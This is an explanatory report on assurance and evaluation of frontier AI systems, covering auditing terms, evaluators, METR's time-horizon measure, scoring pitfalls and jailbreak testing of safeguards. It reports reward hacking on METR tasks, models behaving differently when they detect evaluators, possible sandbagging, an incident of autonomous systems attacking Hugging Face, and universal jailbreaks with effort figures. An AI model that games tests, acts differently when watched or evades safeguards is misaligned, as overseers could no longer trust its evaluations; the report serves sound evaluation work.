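# Assurance methods and evaluation tools for advanced AI systems, and how they are developed

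## What AI assurance is and why highly capable systems strain it

The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) defines AI assurance as measuring and evaluating an AI system and communicating to others how far they can trust it. Communication matters because a test result that a company never shares may help its engineers, but it cannot help a hospital, an insurer or a regulator decide how far to trust the system.

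Some of this work is routine, such as checking a recruitment tool for bias. Assurance is more difficult for the most capable general-purpose models, which write software, plan experiments and operate computers for long stretches with little supervision. The companies that build these models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are called frontier developers.

### The terms, and a comparison with accounting

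AI assurance aims at an arrangement similar to financial auditing. A listed company draws up its own accounts and has reasons to make them look good, and investors cannot inspect its ledgers. An outside accounting firm therefore reads the confidential records, compares them with accounting rules and publishes an opinion that investors rely on. In AI assurance, training records, internal test results and incident logs take the place of the ledgers.

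An evaluation is a particular test or measurement of an AI system, such as a set of virology questions or a timed attempt to break into a practice network. An audit is broader. The auditor uses non-public evidence to check a company's claims, systems and practices against stated criteria. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) adds the term verification for confirming a single claim, such as how much computing power a company says it used for training.

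Certification is a formal statement that a product, process or person meets a published standard. Accreditation is a recognised body's confirmation that an organisation is competent and impartial enough to test, inspect or certify. In the UK, that body is UKAS, the national accreditation service. For example, an accredited laboratory may test a kettle for certification.

The meaning of "audit" varies. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, also borrow from accounting, but they use "audit" for a review of a system's outcomes after deployment, which tends to be punitive. They use "assurance" for work that also examines the processes behind those outcomes, continues throughout the system's life and is meant to improve the system. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to read governance records and interview staff, which Kim and colleagues would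 call assurance. The two groups want much the same work done and differ mostly over connotation, but a buyer who orders "an audit" could get either the narrower review or the broader one.

The remaining terms describe who does the checking. A developer that tests its own model is the first party, and a customer that tests the model before buying it is the second party. A third party neither built nor uses the model, so it has less reason to want a particular answer.

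Auditors can still have reason to go easy on the companies they audit. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard, whose frauds got past their auditors, as examples of what happens when auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. Frontier AI is vulnerable to this problem because the whole industry consists of a handful of potential clients. Brundage and colleagues also describe an "expectations gap" that has persisted through decades of reform, in which the public believes a clean audit rules out fraud but auditors promise less than that.

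### Who does the assessing

Small specialist organisations have done much of the outside testing of frontier models. METR, a nonprofit that accepts no payment for its evaluations, studies how well models carry out long tasks on their own. Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developer did not intend. SecureBio tests models for biological knowledge that could help someone make a weapon. Irregular, a security firm, measures how good models are at hacking.

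The UK and US governments run their own evaluators, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from its first year or so of work, says one reason for a state body to run evaluations is that it can use national security information in its tests. Brundage and colleagues credit the two institutes with finding safety problems before release that the developers then fixed.

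Professional services firms are the newest entrants to AI assurance. Accenture is working with Anthropic, and *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that the defence contractor Booz Allen evaluates AI systems for its clients. Part of these firms' appeal is political. According to Curi, some White House officials and AI executives consider the established safety groups too close to the companies they test.

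All of these belong to a much larger industry. *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), a market survey by the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), counted 524 firms selling AI assurance in Britain, 84 of them specialists. The firms sell advice, training and technical testing tools, and the specialists' main customers are in finance, life sciences and pharmaceuticals. Very few of these firms will ever handle an unreleased frontier model.

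Outside testing of frontier models goes back to GPT-4. METR dates its first report, on GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude, to 17 March 2023. The UK began building its AI Safety Institute that November and was soon testing models before release. Yet Brundage and colleagues found in December 2025 that most evaluators still had only an ordinary user's access, and that assessments were one-off exercises that a few developers volunteered for. Pressure for change rose in 2026, after OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Krywko's news article *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* reported that on 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development and proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies to verify the slowdown. Six days later the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for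 Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than a hundred signatories, linked to statements on the idea by Elon Musk, OpenAI's Sam Altman, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Microsoft's Satya Nadella. In October Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started to receive employee-like access. On 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* introduced a pilot with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Critics in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) called the pilot far narrower than what Altman had promised.

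### Why a general-purpose agent is harder to assure than ordinary software

Testing ordinary software starts from a specification. A payroll program should compute the right tax, so the tester lists some salaries with the correct deductions and checks the program's output against them. A program that passes today will pass tomorrow unless somebody changes it or the machine it runs on. Much of AI assurance still works roughly like this. Kim and colleagues tried their method on a tool that tags business documents and another that helps a public agency allocate housing. Each tool had a single purpose, so the assessors could identify who built it, who used it and whom it affected, and tailor their questions accordingly.

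An agent, meaning a model that pursues a goal by taking actions with software tools, has no fixed list of uses. The same agent may draft a contract and search a codebase for security holes. Staff at the AI Security Institute therefore start with a serious harm, map the steps that lead to it, and test whether a model helps with those steps. This makes testing manageable, but it mainly finds dangers that somebody has already thought of. The institute acknowledges that the range of uses makes it hard to anticipate every risk.

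Developers don't specify a model's abilities in advance. Training produces them, and people discover them afterwards by trying the model on different tasks. The AI Security Institute notes that users can extend a model in ways nobody foresaw, through cleverer prompts, further training or new software. If an outsider releases a better agent framework, an existing model may be able to do more, so a finding about its abilities can go out of date even though the model hasn't changed.

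More generally, a model has no single level of performance to measure. Results depend on how much computation the tester allows and on the harness, the software that gives the model tools, memory and further attempts. Elicitation is the effort to draw out the strongest performance, or the worst behaviour, that a system can produce within a stated budget. The institute wrote that it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to match the best performance a determined user could get. A low score may therefore mean that the model cannot do the task or that the tester gave up too early.

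In its August 2026 update on GPT-5.6, OpenAI explained that it runs safety tests at the lowest reasoning setting, where the model thinks least before it answers, because that resembles most use. It runs capability tests at maximum effort to find the upper bound of what the model can do. Both choices make sense, but the safety results do not establish how the model behaves at maximum effort.

The speed at which developers replace their models also strains assurance. METR lists nine evaluation reports for 2025, five of which covered a new OpenAI model. The AI Security Institute expected a light automated assessment to take one to two weeks, including the write-up, and a deep one with expert testers to take several weeks. Formal certification is slower. The UK government cites a survey in which approval under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying secure IT products, took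 six months to a year on average. METR reported on GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025 and on GPT-5 on 7 August, so on that timetable GPT-4.5 would have been certified after its successor was out.

Smaller changes matter too, because developers often update a system without asking assessors to re-examine it. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds and to expire when those conditions are no longer met.

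Finally, the system may recognise that it is being tested. This is rare in ordinary products. Volkswagen's diesel cars recognised emissions tests because engineers had programmed them to, but a language model can develop this ability in training without anyone intending it. Krywko describes an experiment from August 2026 in which Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, gave frontier models the same tasks while varying who the user appeared to be. The effects were small on average, but when the user appeared to work at an AI lab, the models' answers tended to be more cautious and their reasoning longer and more critical. Older models sometimes mentioned in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer ones no longer do, according to Transluce's head, Jacob Steinhardt.

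The experiment undercuts the assumption that a model behaves the same way with an assessor as with anyone else, though it does not demonstrate sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test. The remedy is in dispute. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about thirty AI companies, told Krywko that assessors must sample a model's behaviour when it does not detect that they are looking. Steinhardt objected that sampling does not let anyone anticipate new problems.

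The way companies schedule outside tests also complicates assurance. These tests have usually come just before public release, on the finished model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator, but the point about timing doesn't depend on Apollo's word, since a developer can use a model internally long before outsiders can test it.

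### Four barriers

In September 2025 the UK government set out why third-party AI assurance was not keeping up, citing problems with quality, skills, information access and innovation. It was describing the whole British market, but the same problems affect frontier models, usually more severely.

The quality problem is that buyers cannot tell good assurance from bad. Technical standards are still developing, and no UKAS-accredited organisation issued any of the existing certifications for competence in AI assurance. The government also cites a World Privacy Forum report suggesting that up to 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could cause harm.

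An assessor may need to know machine learning, law, governance and standards, and there is no clear route into the job. Research with the Alan Turing Institute found that firms trained their auditors in-house because outside courses were expensive and taught little of practical use. Chiodo wants a stricter requirement for frontier work, with an audit team that mirrors the development team role for role. This means hiring auditors from the same small pool of people as the developers.

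The first barrier assessors face is getting information. Companies withhold training data and other details for commercial reasons, to meet delivery deadlines, or because they do not see the risk. Some worry that sharing more than an assessment requires would weaken their security, which is reasonable when there is no agreement on how much information assessors need.

The innovation barrier keeps people from inventing the tests that the next generation of systems will need. It is separate from the problem of poor access, which stops an assessor from running a known test on a particular system. The government traces the innovation barrier to three causes.

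One is that assessors cannot see how developers build their systems, so they cannot prepare tools for capabilities still in development. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes an example, though OpenAI presents it as a success. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify, the company wanted to know how dangerous a malicious user could make it. This required retraining the model for harm on a large scale. OpenAI did this itself and asked outside assessors to review the method, on the grounds that few organisations beyond the major labs have the infrastructure or expertise to run such an experiment. The reviewers' comments changed the final procedure, but the developer had devised the method, and people who only review methods get little practice at devising them.

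Another cause is the weak financial incentive to invest in new methods, which the government notes but says little to explain. DSIT's earlier survey suggests a partial explanation. Most buyers of assurance want to protect their reputation, and members of the public judge a technology by familiar brands, word of mouth and quality marks, so a better test earns its inventor little. A test for frontier models also has very few potential customers, any of whom can refuse access, and the next model may make the test obsolete.

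Larger sums have begun to appear. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) reports that the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work. The amount is substantial, but half would come from a company under assessment, and building capacity to carry out evaluations is different from researching better ones. Anthropic also acknowledges in the announcement that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation.

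The last cause is that Britain has few forums, the government found, where people with different expertise can work on assurance methods together. Developers know how they trained a model, the organisations deploying it see how it fails in use, and lawyers and ethicists know what a failure would mean. The government's own Fairness Innovation Challenge had spent just over £500,000 on four projects, all about auditing for bias. The AI Security Institute researches the security risks of advanced AI rather than assurance across the whole supply chain. Singapore began a pilot in February 2025 that pairs assurance firms with organisations deploying generative AI applications. This helps with testing those applications but does not involve the companies that train the underlying models. The UK's main response to the innovation barrier was an £11 million fund for new assurance methods.

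## Measuring what a model can do

Assurance of a frontier model usually starts with its capabilities. For example, a developer needs strong protection against a model helping to build a bioweapon only if the model could help. To measure a capability, an evaluator chooses a claim to test, selects tasks, runs the model in a harness, sets a budget, scores the attempts and calculates an estimate from the scores. Each of these choices can change the result, sometimes by a factor of two, even when the model stays the same.

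A model that completes a hard task fairly has shown that it can do it. A model that fails may lack the ability, or it may have run out of budget or been given a faulty task. Tests are therefore much better at showing that a model can do something than that it can't. However, a developer arguing that a release is safe usually needs to show what the model can't do.

### The claim

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026) divides the claims that evaluators test into capability, comparison and safeguard claims, each of which needs a different harness.

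| Claim | Suitable harness | What the evaluator should report |
|---|---|---|
| Capability: the model can do tasks of this type | The strongest credible setup, with the tools and budget a capable user would have | The setup, the budget and cost, and why the setup is a fair stand-in for the claim |
| Comparison: one model outperforms another | One shared harness, or a fixed set chosen in advance, with the same tasks, scoring and budget | The shared setup, its cost and its known limitations |
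| Safeguard: the protections withstand this kind of attack | The setup that produces the strongest credible attack by the adversary in question | The safeguards in place, the method of attack, the harness and the effort allowed |

A result that supports one of these claims may be useless for another. GPT-5.5 did better on OpenAI's cyber ranges, which are practice networks for simulated attacks, when the harness used compaction, a method of preserving relevant context during long runs. An evaluator comparing several companies' models might leave compaction out to treat every model the same. The comparison could be sound, but the score would underestimate what GPT-5.5 can do for an attacker with a better harness. If the evaluator builds the best harness for each model, OpenAI wants the report to call the result a comparison of systems, because the harnesses differ as well as the models.

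OpenAI has a stake in these rules because evaluators test its models. It asks evaluators to run at least a baseline through Codex, its own coding agent, on the grounds that people are likely to use the models that way. That is a sensible minimum for capability claims. The playbook also suggests using Codex's open-source command-line version as a fixed harness for comparing coding agents from different companies. The case for this is weaker, because a developer presumably tunes its models and its harness to work well together. Using several harnesses, which the playbook also allows, would reduce the problem.

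The playbook does not try to settle how outsiders should test what a model tends to do, as opposed to what it can do.

### The tasks

The claim being tested determines which tasks are relevant. METR, a nonprofit, wants to know how much a model can do on its own, so it uses tasks of widely varying length. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* takes tasks from two existing collections, RE-Bench and HCAST, and from a set of short software tasks. Most of the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. Every task is self-contained, and a program can check whether the agent succeeded.

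These properties make the test repeatable, but they exclude much of the work people do, which may depend on last week's conversation or on knowing a particular codebase. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks. They also scored substantially lower when METR judged their work as a whole rather than by an automatic check.

Readers also need something to compare a score with. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) checked three developers' reports from spring 2025 against STREAM, a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model only with other Gemini models, so readers could see progress but couldn't judge its significance. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores. Gemini beat the experts on three tests and was plausibly within the margin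 of error of their scores on the other three, although the experts had answered a harder version of one test.

A test's answer format can hide a difference between models. OpenAI's report on o3 included SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, which asks how to fix problems in laboratory protocols. SecureBio had not yet published its recommended format, and OpenAI had the models pick one correct answer from a list. Both o3 and its predecessor, o1, scored 59%. SecureBio later tested both models in its recommended format, which requires them to identify every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%.

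### The harness and the budget

METR starts evaluating a new model on a small development set of tasks. Staff use this set to choose a harness, which METR calls a scaffold, and to fix failures caused by the setup rather than the model. They then run each task in a larger test set six times independently. Keeping the two sets separate prevents staff from tuning the harness to the tasks they will score. The process takes at least one to two weeks, including restarts and review.

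Changing the harness sometimes has little effect on results. In January 2026 METR moved from its own evaluation software, Vivaria, to Inspect, the open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) compares the results of five models run on the same tasks under both. GPT-4o and o3 did better under Vivaria by a small but statistically significant amount, though all five estimates stayed within their earlier margins of error. Larger differences appear when a harness lacks something that a long task requires. A model may finish a task in a harness that saves its state and retries failed actions, but never complete it in a simpler harness.

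The budget covers the number of tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), the time, the number of attempts and the money that the evaluator allows. OpenAI reports that raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved performance on the UK AI Security Institute's cyber ranges by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at 100 million, so the institute had not measured what the models could do with more tokens.

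OpenAI recommends that, when a larger budget would still improve the score, evaluators report it as performance under one harness and budget, and as a lower bound on capability. In a safeguard test, a budget larger than any plausible attacker's exaggerates the danger.

A reader can apply this advice only if the developer discloses the setup. Reed and colleagues examined three of the most detailed reports available in spring 2025. None gave full details of its elicitation or stated concretely what result would have falsified its conclusions about capability.

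### Scoring the attempts

An evaluator who has finished the runs still has to find out whether the passes were real passes and the failures real failures.

Reward hacking produces false passes, in which the model gets credit through a shortcut in the task or the scoring without doing the work that the evaluator wanted to measure. A model asked to make a program run faster might alter the timer. When METR tested GPT-5.4, the raw results implied that the model could handle tasks that take a person about 13 hours. Reviewers found that some of the successes came from reward hacking, and the estimate fell to about 6 hours once METR excluded them. METR's estimates for the leading models have doubled about every 131 days since 2023, so the decision about which runs to disqualify changed the estimate by the equivalent of nearly five months of progress.

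METR finds such cases by using language models and keyword searches to flag suspicious runs, and staff look for others by hand. Several people then review the flagged runs and decide which to rescore. OpenAI wants evaluators to publish which successes they disqualified, why, and how much this changed the result. Some cases will be debatable, such as a shortcut that the instructions did not forbid. A disqualified run also does not show whether the model could have done the task without cheating.

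Contamination also inflates scores. The task, its answer or a close variant may have appeared in the training data, or an agent with web access may find it during the test. Evaluators can reduce the risk by writing new tasks or keeping them private. They can also check whether the model can reproduce details of a task before starting it.

These checks won't catch a developer that trains heavily on tasks similar to those in the test. The LessWrong post *How to game the METR plot* pointed out that an older version of METR's suite had only 14 tasks in the range of lengths that mattered most for the leading models, so one or two extra successes would raise the result significantly. A company could collect machine learning and cybersecurity prompts and train on them. The model would get better at those tasks without any answers leaking, but its score would be a weaker measure of its ability on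 other tasks.

Refusals lower a model's score. Suppose a model refuses 20 of 100 tasks and solves 60 of the 80 it attempts. Its score is 60% if refusals count as failures and 75% if they are excluded. Its true ability could differ from both figures, because the refused tasks may be the hardest or the most dangerous ones. OpenAI asks evaluators to report how many samples refusals affected. When the claim is about capability, it is better to test a version of the model that doesn't refuse, if the developer will provide one.

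Faulty tasks can make a score too low or too high. A score can be too low because a missing file or an unreliable service makes a task impossible, or because the scoring program may require a detail that is missing from the instructions. It can be too high if a software repository's history contains the corrected code, which the agent can copy. These faults are common even in careful work. For its January 2026 revision, METR removed 15 of the 170 tasks in its original suite and changed the definitions of another 40, generally because the description was confusing, the scoring had errors or the task was easy to reward-hack.

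Evaluators find faults in an evaluation by reading records of the runs and having people attempt the tasks under the same conditions. If a skilled person can complete a task with the same instructions and tools, the task is at least possible. OpenAI recommends reviewing samples for all these faults in every assessment, because a more capable model may find a shortcut that earlier models missed. A model might also fail on purpose, which would produce the same score as a real inability.

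### How far to trust a score

Suppose a model passes 60 of 100 independent tasks. The standard error is the square root of 0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 100, or about 0.049. A 95% confidence interval extends about twice that far on either side, so the score is 60% plus or minus roughly 10 points. Halving the margin takes four times as many tasks. If a second model scores 65% on another 100 tasks of the same kind, the evaluator can't tell which model is better. Giving both models the same tasks and comparing their results task by task helps, because differences in difficulty largely cancel out. METR used this method to compare two evaluation tools, Vivaria and Inspect.

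Test tasks are often not independent. If 100 tasks came in 20 families of five variants, and the model always passed or failed a whole family together, the evaluator would have only 20 independent observations, and the margin of error would be more than 20 percentage points. METR allows for this by calculating its confidence intervals over task families as well as over individual tasks and runs.

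Running the same tasks again adds less information than running new ones. METR tested GPT-5 on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours. It succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. More runs would give a better estimate for the mixed third, but would not reduce the chance that METR had happened to pick unusually easy or hard tasks.

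For dangerous abilities, even a success rate low enough to look harmless may matter, because an attacker can keep trying. Where success can be measured over repeated attempts, OpenAI therefore recommends reporting the expected cost per success, which is the cost of an attempt divided by the success rate. If an attempt costs 20 dollars and works 2% of the time (again, the numbers are invented), the attacker needs 50 attempts and spends 1,000 dollars on average.

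The calculation assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success and that the attacker can tell when one has worked. The GPT-5 results show why the first assumption needs checking. If a model always solves half the tasks and never solves the other half, its average success rate is 50%, but retrying a task it never solves adds cost without producing a success. The evaluator should calculate the cost separately for each task that has enough runs.

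A model that scores zero on a test may still succeed occasionally. After 100 independent failures, a success rate of up to about 3% is still consistent with the data at the usual 95% confidence level. If the rate were 3% and each attempt cost 20 dollars, a success would cost less than 700 dollars on average.

### METR's time horizon

The percentage of tasks a model completes depends on which tasks the evaluator included, so it is hard to interpret or to compare over several years. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposed describing a model by the length of the tasks it can do, measured by how long they take a skilled person. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it is expected to succeed half the time.

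METR first estimates a human time for each task, usually by paying professionals to attempt it and taking the geometric mean of the successful times. It then runs the model on the tasks and fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that runs from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)}}$$

Here *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the model's horizon, and the slope *β* sets how quickly the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. METR chooses the *h* and *β* that best fit the record of passes and failures. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and the probability is one half. Because of the logarithm, each doubling of task length changes the exponent by the same amount, whether from one minute to two or from four hours to eight.

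Take an invented model with a horizon of two hours and a slope of 0.7. The curve gives the following chances of success.

| Human time for the task | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 89% |
| 30 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 67% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 4 hours | 33% |
| 8 hours | 20% |

The model's 80% horizon is therefore about 30 minutes, a quarter of its 50% horizon. Someone who wants to delegate work without checking it would care more about the shorter figure, and might well want a 99% horizon. METR doesn't report one because estimating it would require many more very short tasks, and a handful of faulty tasks could skew the estimate.

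Multiple-choice tests need an adjustment for guessing, since a model that guesses among four options is right a quarter of the time. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the time-horizon method to nine existing benchmarks and added a term for chance accuracy. The horizon grew exponentially in other fields too, but its length differed greatly between fields.

The horizon measures tasks by how long they take people, though it is often misread as the time a model can work unattended. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a two-hour task may take a model far less than two hours. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems don't make a thousand-hour task, because different people, or different copies of a model, could do them separately. METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or freelancer, who is new to the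 project, could do in two hours. An experienced member of the team might need much less time.

The choice of tasks has a large effect on the measured horizon. When METR enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks in January 2026, its estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214 and its estimate for a version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, although the models had not changed. METR attributes most of the movement to the new tasks and to random variation between runs. The changes also made progress since 2023 look faster, with the horizon doubling every 131 days instead of every 165.

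The human times are another weak point. METR counts only successful attempts, and for some tasks it has no reliable human time and uses an expert's guess. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, LessWrong contributor ErnestScribbler (2026) redid the analysis in November with these uncertainties included. Taking failed attempts into account raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A consistent error in the human times, as large as the usual spread between people, would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. This makes sense because multiplying every horizon by the same factor doesn't change the growth rate. METR may also have recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, which would affect the growth rate, but ErnestScribbler could not test for that without more data.

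*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) questions METR's formula, which assumes that a task's difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. Fithian instead estimated the shape of this relationship from data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Outside that range, the relationship is close to the one METR assumed. A model that goes from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one has therefore advanced much less than one that goes from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both have improved tenfold. This complicates claims of acceleration that rely on counting doublings across the 2-to-30-minute range.

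The time horizon is fairly reliable for comparing models that took the same test, but the exact number of hours is much less reliable, particularly for the best models.

### When the hard tasks run out

To estimate where a model's success rate falls to one half, METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks it passes. Other tests also need tasks of both kinds. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* points out that two models can both score 100% even though one is much better than the other. A benchmark distinguishes between models only while they score in the middle of its range, and models now pass through the middle quickly. Researchers call a test saturated when the leading models have reached the top of its range.

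When a task suite is saturated, estimating the horizon requires guessing the shape of the curve. Suppose the longest tasks take people eight hours and a model passes 80% of them. Its horizon must be beyond eight hours, where there is no data. In the formula above, a slope of 0.5 would put the horizon at about 55 hours, a slope of 0.7 at about 32, and a slope of 1 at about 21. The evaluator has to estimate the slope from shorter tasks and hope that it also holds for longer ones.

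In early 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, called the benchmark nearly saturated in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* and warned against taking the number literally. The newsletter Understanding AI quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." In May, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

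Longer tasks are the obvious solution, but they are expensive. According to the LessWrong post *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, many academics were shocked in 2024 when GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, cost $100,000 to make. Timing people on agent tasks costs more as the tasks get longer. In a hypothetical suite of 50 tasks, paying two professionals $100 an hour to spend 40 hours each on every task would cost $400,000. That excludes the cost of writing the tasks and of failed attempts. Given such costs, it is unsurprising that METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in its January suite.

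METR responded on 20 November 2026 with a new round of tests, presented in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It kept the time horizon as its measure but added tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that, on these tests, recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. METR can test for longer horizons partly because most of the human times in the new suite are estimated rather than measured. ErnestScribbler's factor of 2.3 gives some idea of how much that could matter if the estimates are consistently too high or too low.

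METR also added open-ended tasks that no program can grade. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes one in which models designed new AI evaluations. METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful, but Faisal writes that they rated Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas every model had been clearly below it a year earlier. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did less well than people. Tasks like these are harder to saturate, but METR has only a few of them and the scores depend on the judgement of a small staff, so it is difficult to fit a trend or calculate a meaningful margin of error.

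The third change is that METR now has an additional capability measure, MCI, alongside the horizon. Epoch AI has a comparable measure, ECI, which combines many benchmarks on one scale so that no single saturated test decides the result. Combining tests does not remove the influence of the budget. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports on a METR note from 5 December about why OpenAI's figures on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, broke from their earlier trend while ECI and MCI did not. METR suggests that models may differ in how well they use additional output tokens. This is only a hypothesis, and METR had reviewed the note less thoroughly than its usual research. If the hypothesis is right, the ranking of two models could depend on how long the evaluator lets them work.

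High scores on these measures have not yet carried over fully to ordinary work. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolations of METR's horizon with figures that OpenAI and Google published about AI use inside their companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolations were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam derived the extrapolations from ECI scores rather than from METR tests of the same models, so part of the gap may come from the conversion. The rest is roughly what one would expect from METR's own warnings about messy work, though it is strikingly large.

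A strong result on a test of this kind supports the claim that a model can do at least this much on self-contained tasks of this type, with this harness and budget. That is often enough to show that a model has crossed a danger threshold. Showing that it remains below one requires a test so hard that the model fails even after serious elicitation. For some abilities no such test exists, so developers turn to other evidence. Anthropic, for example, surveyed researchers on whether Claude could fully automate the job of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company, and they said no. People who use a model every day know things about it that no benchmark covers, but these researchers were also judging their own employer's product.

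## Testing safeguards and conduct

A model that can find and exploit security holes without help might still be safe to release if its safeguards keep criminals from using that ability and the model doesn't break into anything on its own initiative. Capability tests don't show whether either condition holds, so evaluators also attack the safeguards, and they put the model in situations where it could misbehave and record what it does.

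### Whether the protections hold

Developers usually combine several safeguards. OpenAI trained GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, to refuse requests that would clearly help an attacker. A fast classifier also flags conversations about cybersecurity for a second model, which blocks the riskiest answers. OpenAI can restrict or suspend suspicious accounts, and it gives verified security professionals wider access.

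A tester has to state which of these layers were active, because an attack can get past one and fail at the next. In OpenAI's biological tests of GPT-5.5, persistent experts got the model to give prohibited help, but a classifier identified the serious cases. Testing the model alone would therefore have shown a failure, even though the system as a whole would have passed.

The tester also has to describe the attacker's skill, time and money. Protections that stop a novice with an afternoon may not stop an expert with a month and automated tools. OpenAI points out that a test using simple prompts doesn't support claims about more sophisticated attacks.

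How testers define failure matters just as much. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) counts an answer as a failure if it breaks the developer's own policy, but warns that such an answer may not be dangerous, since it could be wrong or too technical for a novice to use. Testers look especially for a universal jailbreak, a single attack that works across many harmful requests, because an attacker who has one doesn't need a new attack for each request.

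By December 2025 AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The answers it extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards. But the effort required varied greatly. AISI attacked the protections against biological misuse in two leading systems released six months apart. An expert broke the earlier system's protections in 10 minutes using a publicly known weakness, while breaking the later system's took more than seven hours and a new attack.

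Biological misuse is among the best-defended topics. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025) put the effort needed to bypass safeguards at five hours for biological requests and ten minutes for other harmful content. Davies, who leads AISI's red team (the staff who play the attacker), also reported that open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, were 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. More capable models were not reliably safer. In data from a public attack competition, differences in general ability accounted for less than 10% of the variation in resistance to attack. AISI attributes most of the variation to how much work developers put into their defences.

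Expert hours are a helpful unit because a reader can compare them with the effort a real attacker could put in. But each figure is one team's time to its first success, and a luckier team might have succeeded sooner. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so expert hours may now be a poorer measure of the resources an attack requires.

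AISI's test of GPT-5.5 ended without establishing whether the final safeguards worked. Its experts needed six hours to find a universal jailbreak, which worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had supplied. According to Davies in The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), the company normally then tries to fix the problem and reports back. OpenAI updated the safeguards, but the version it provided had a configuration problem, and AISI couldn't verify that the final set-up worked. OpenAI reports that the final version blocked every serious jailbreak its hired testers had found and verified. This shows that OpenAI fixed the known attacks, but not how long an expert would need to find another.

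OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests on a set of cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, but an attacker can try again. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who made 20 attempts would succeed at least once about 83% of the time, though the other safeguards would lower that figure. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a stricter test for persistent attackers, which the model passes only if it withstands every attempt in a fixed budget.

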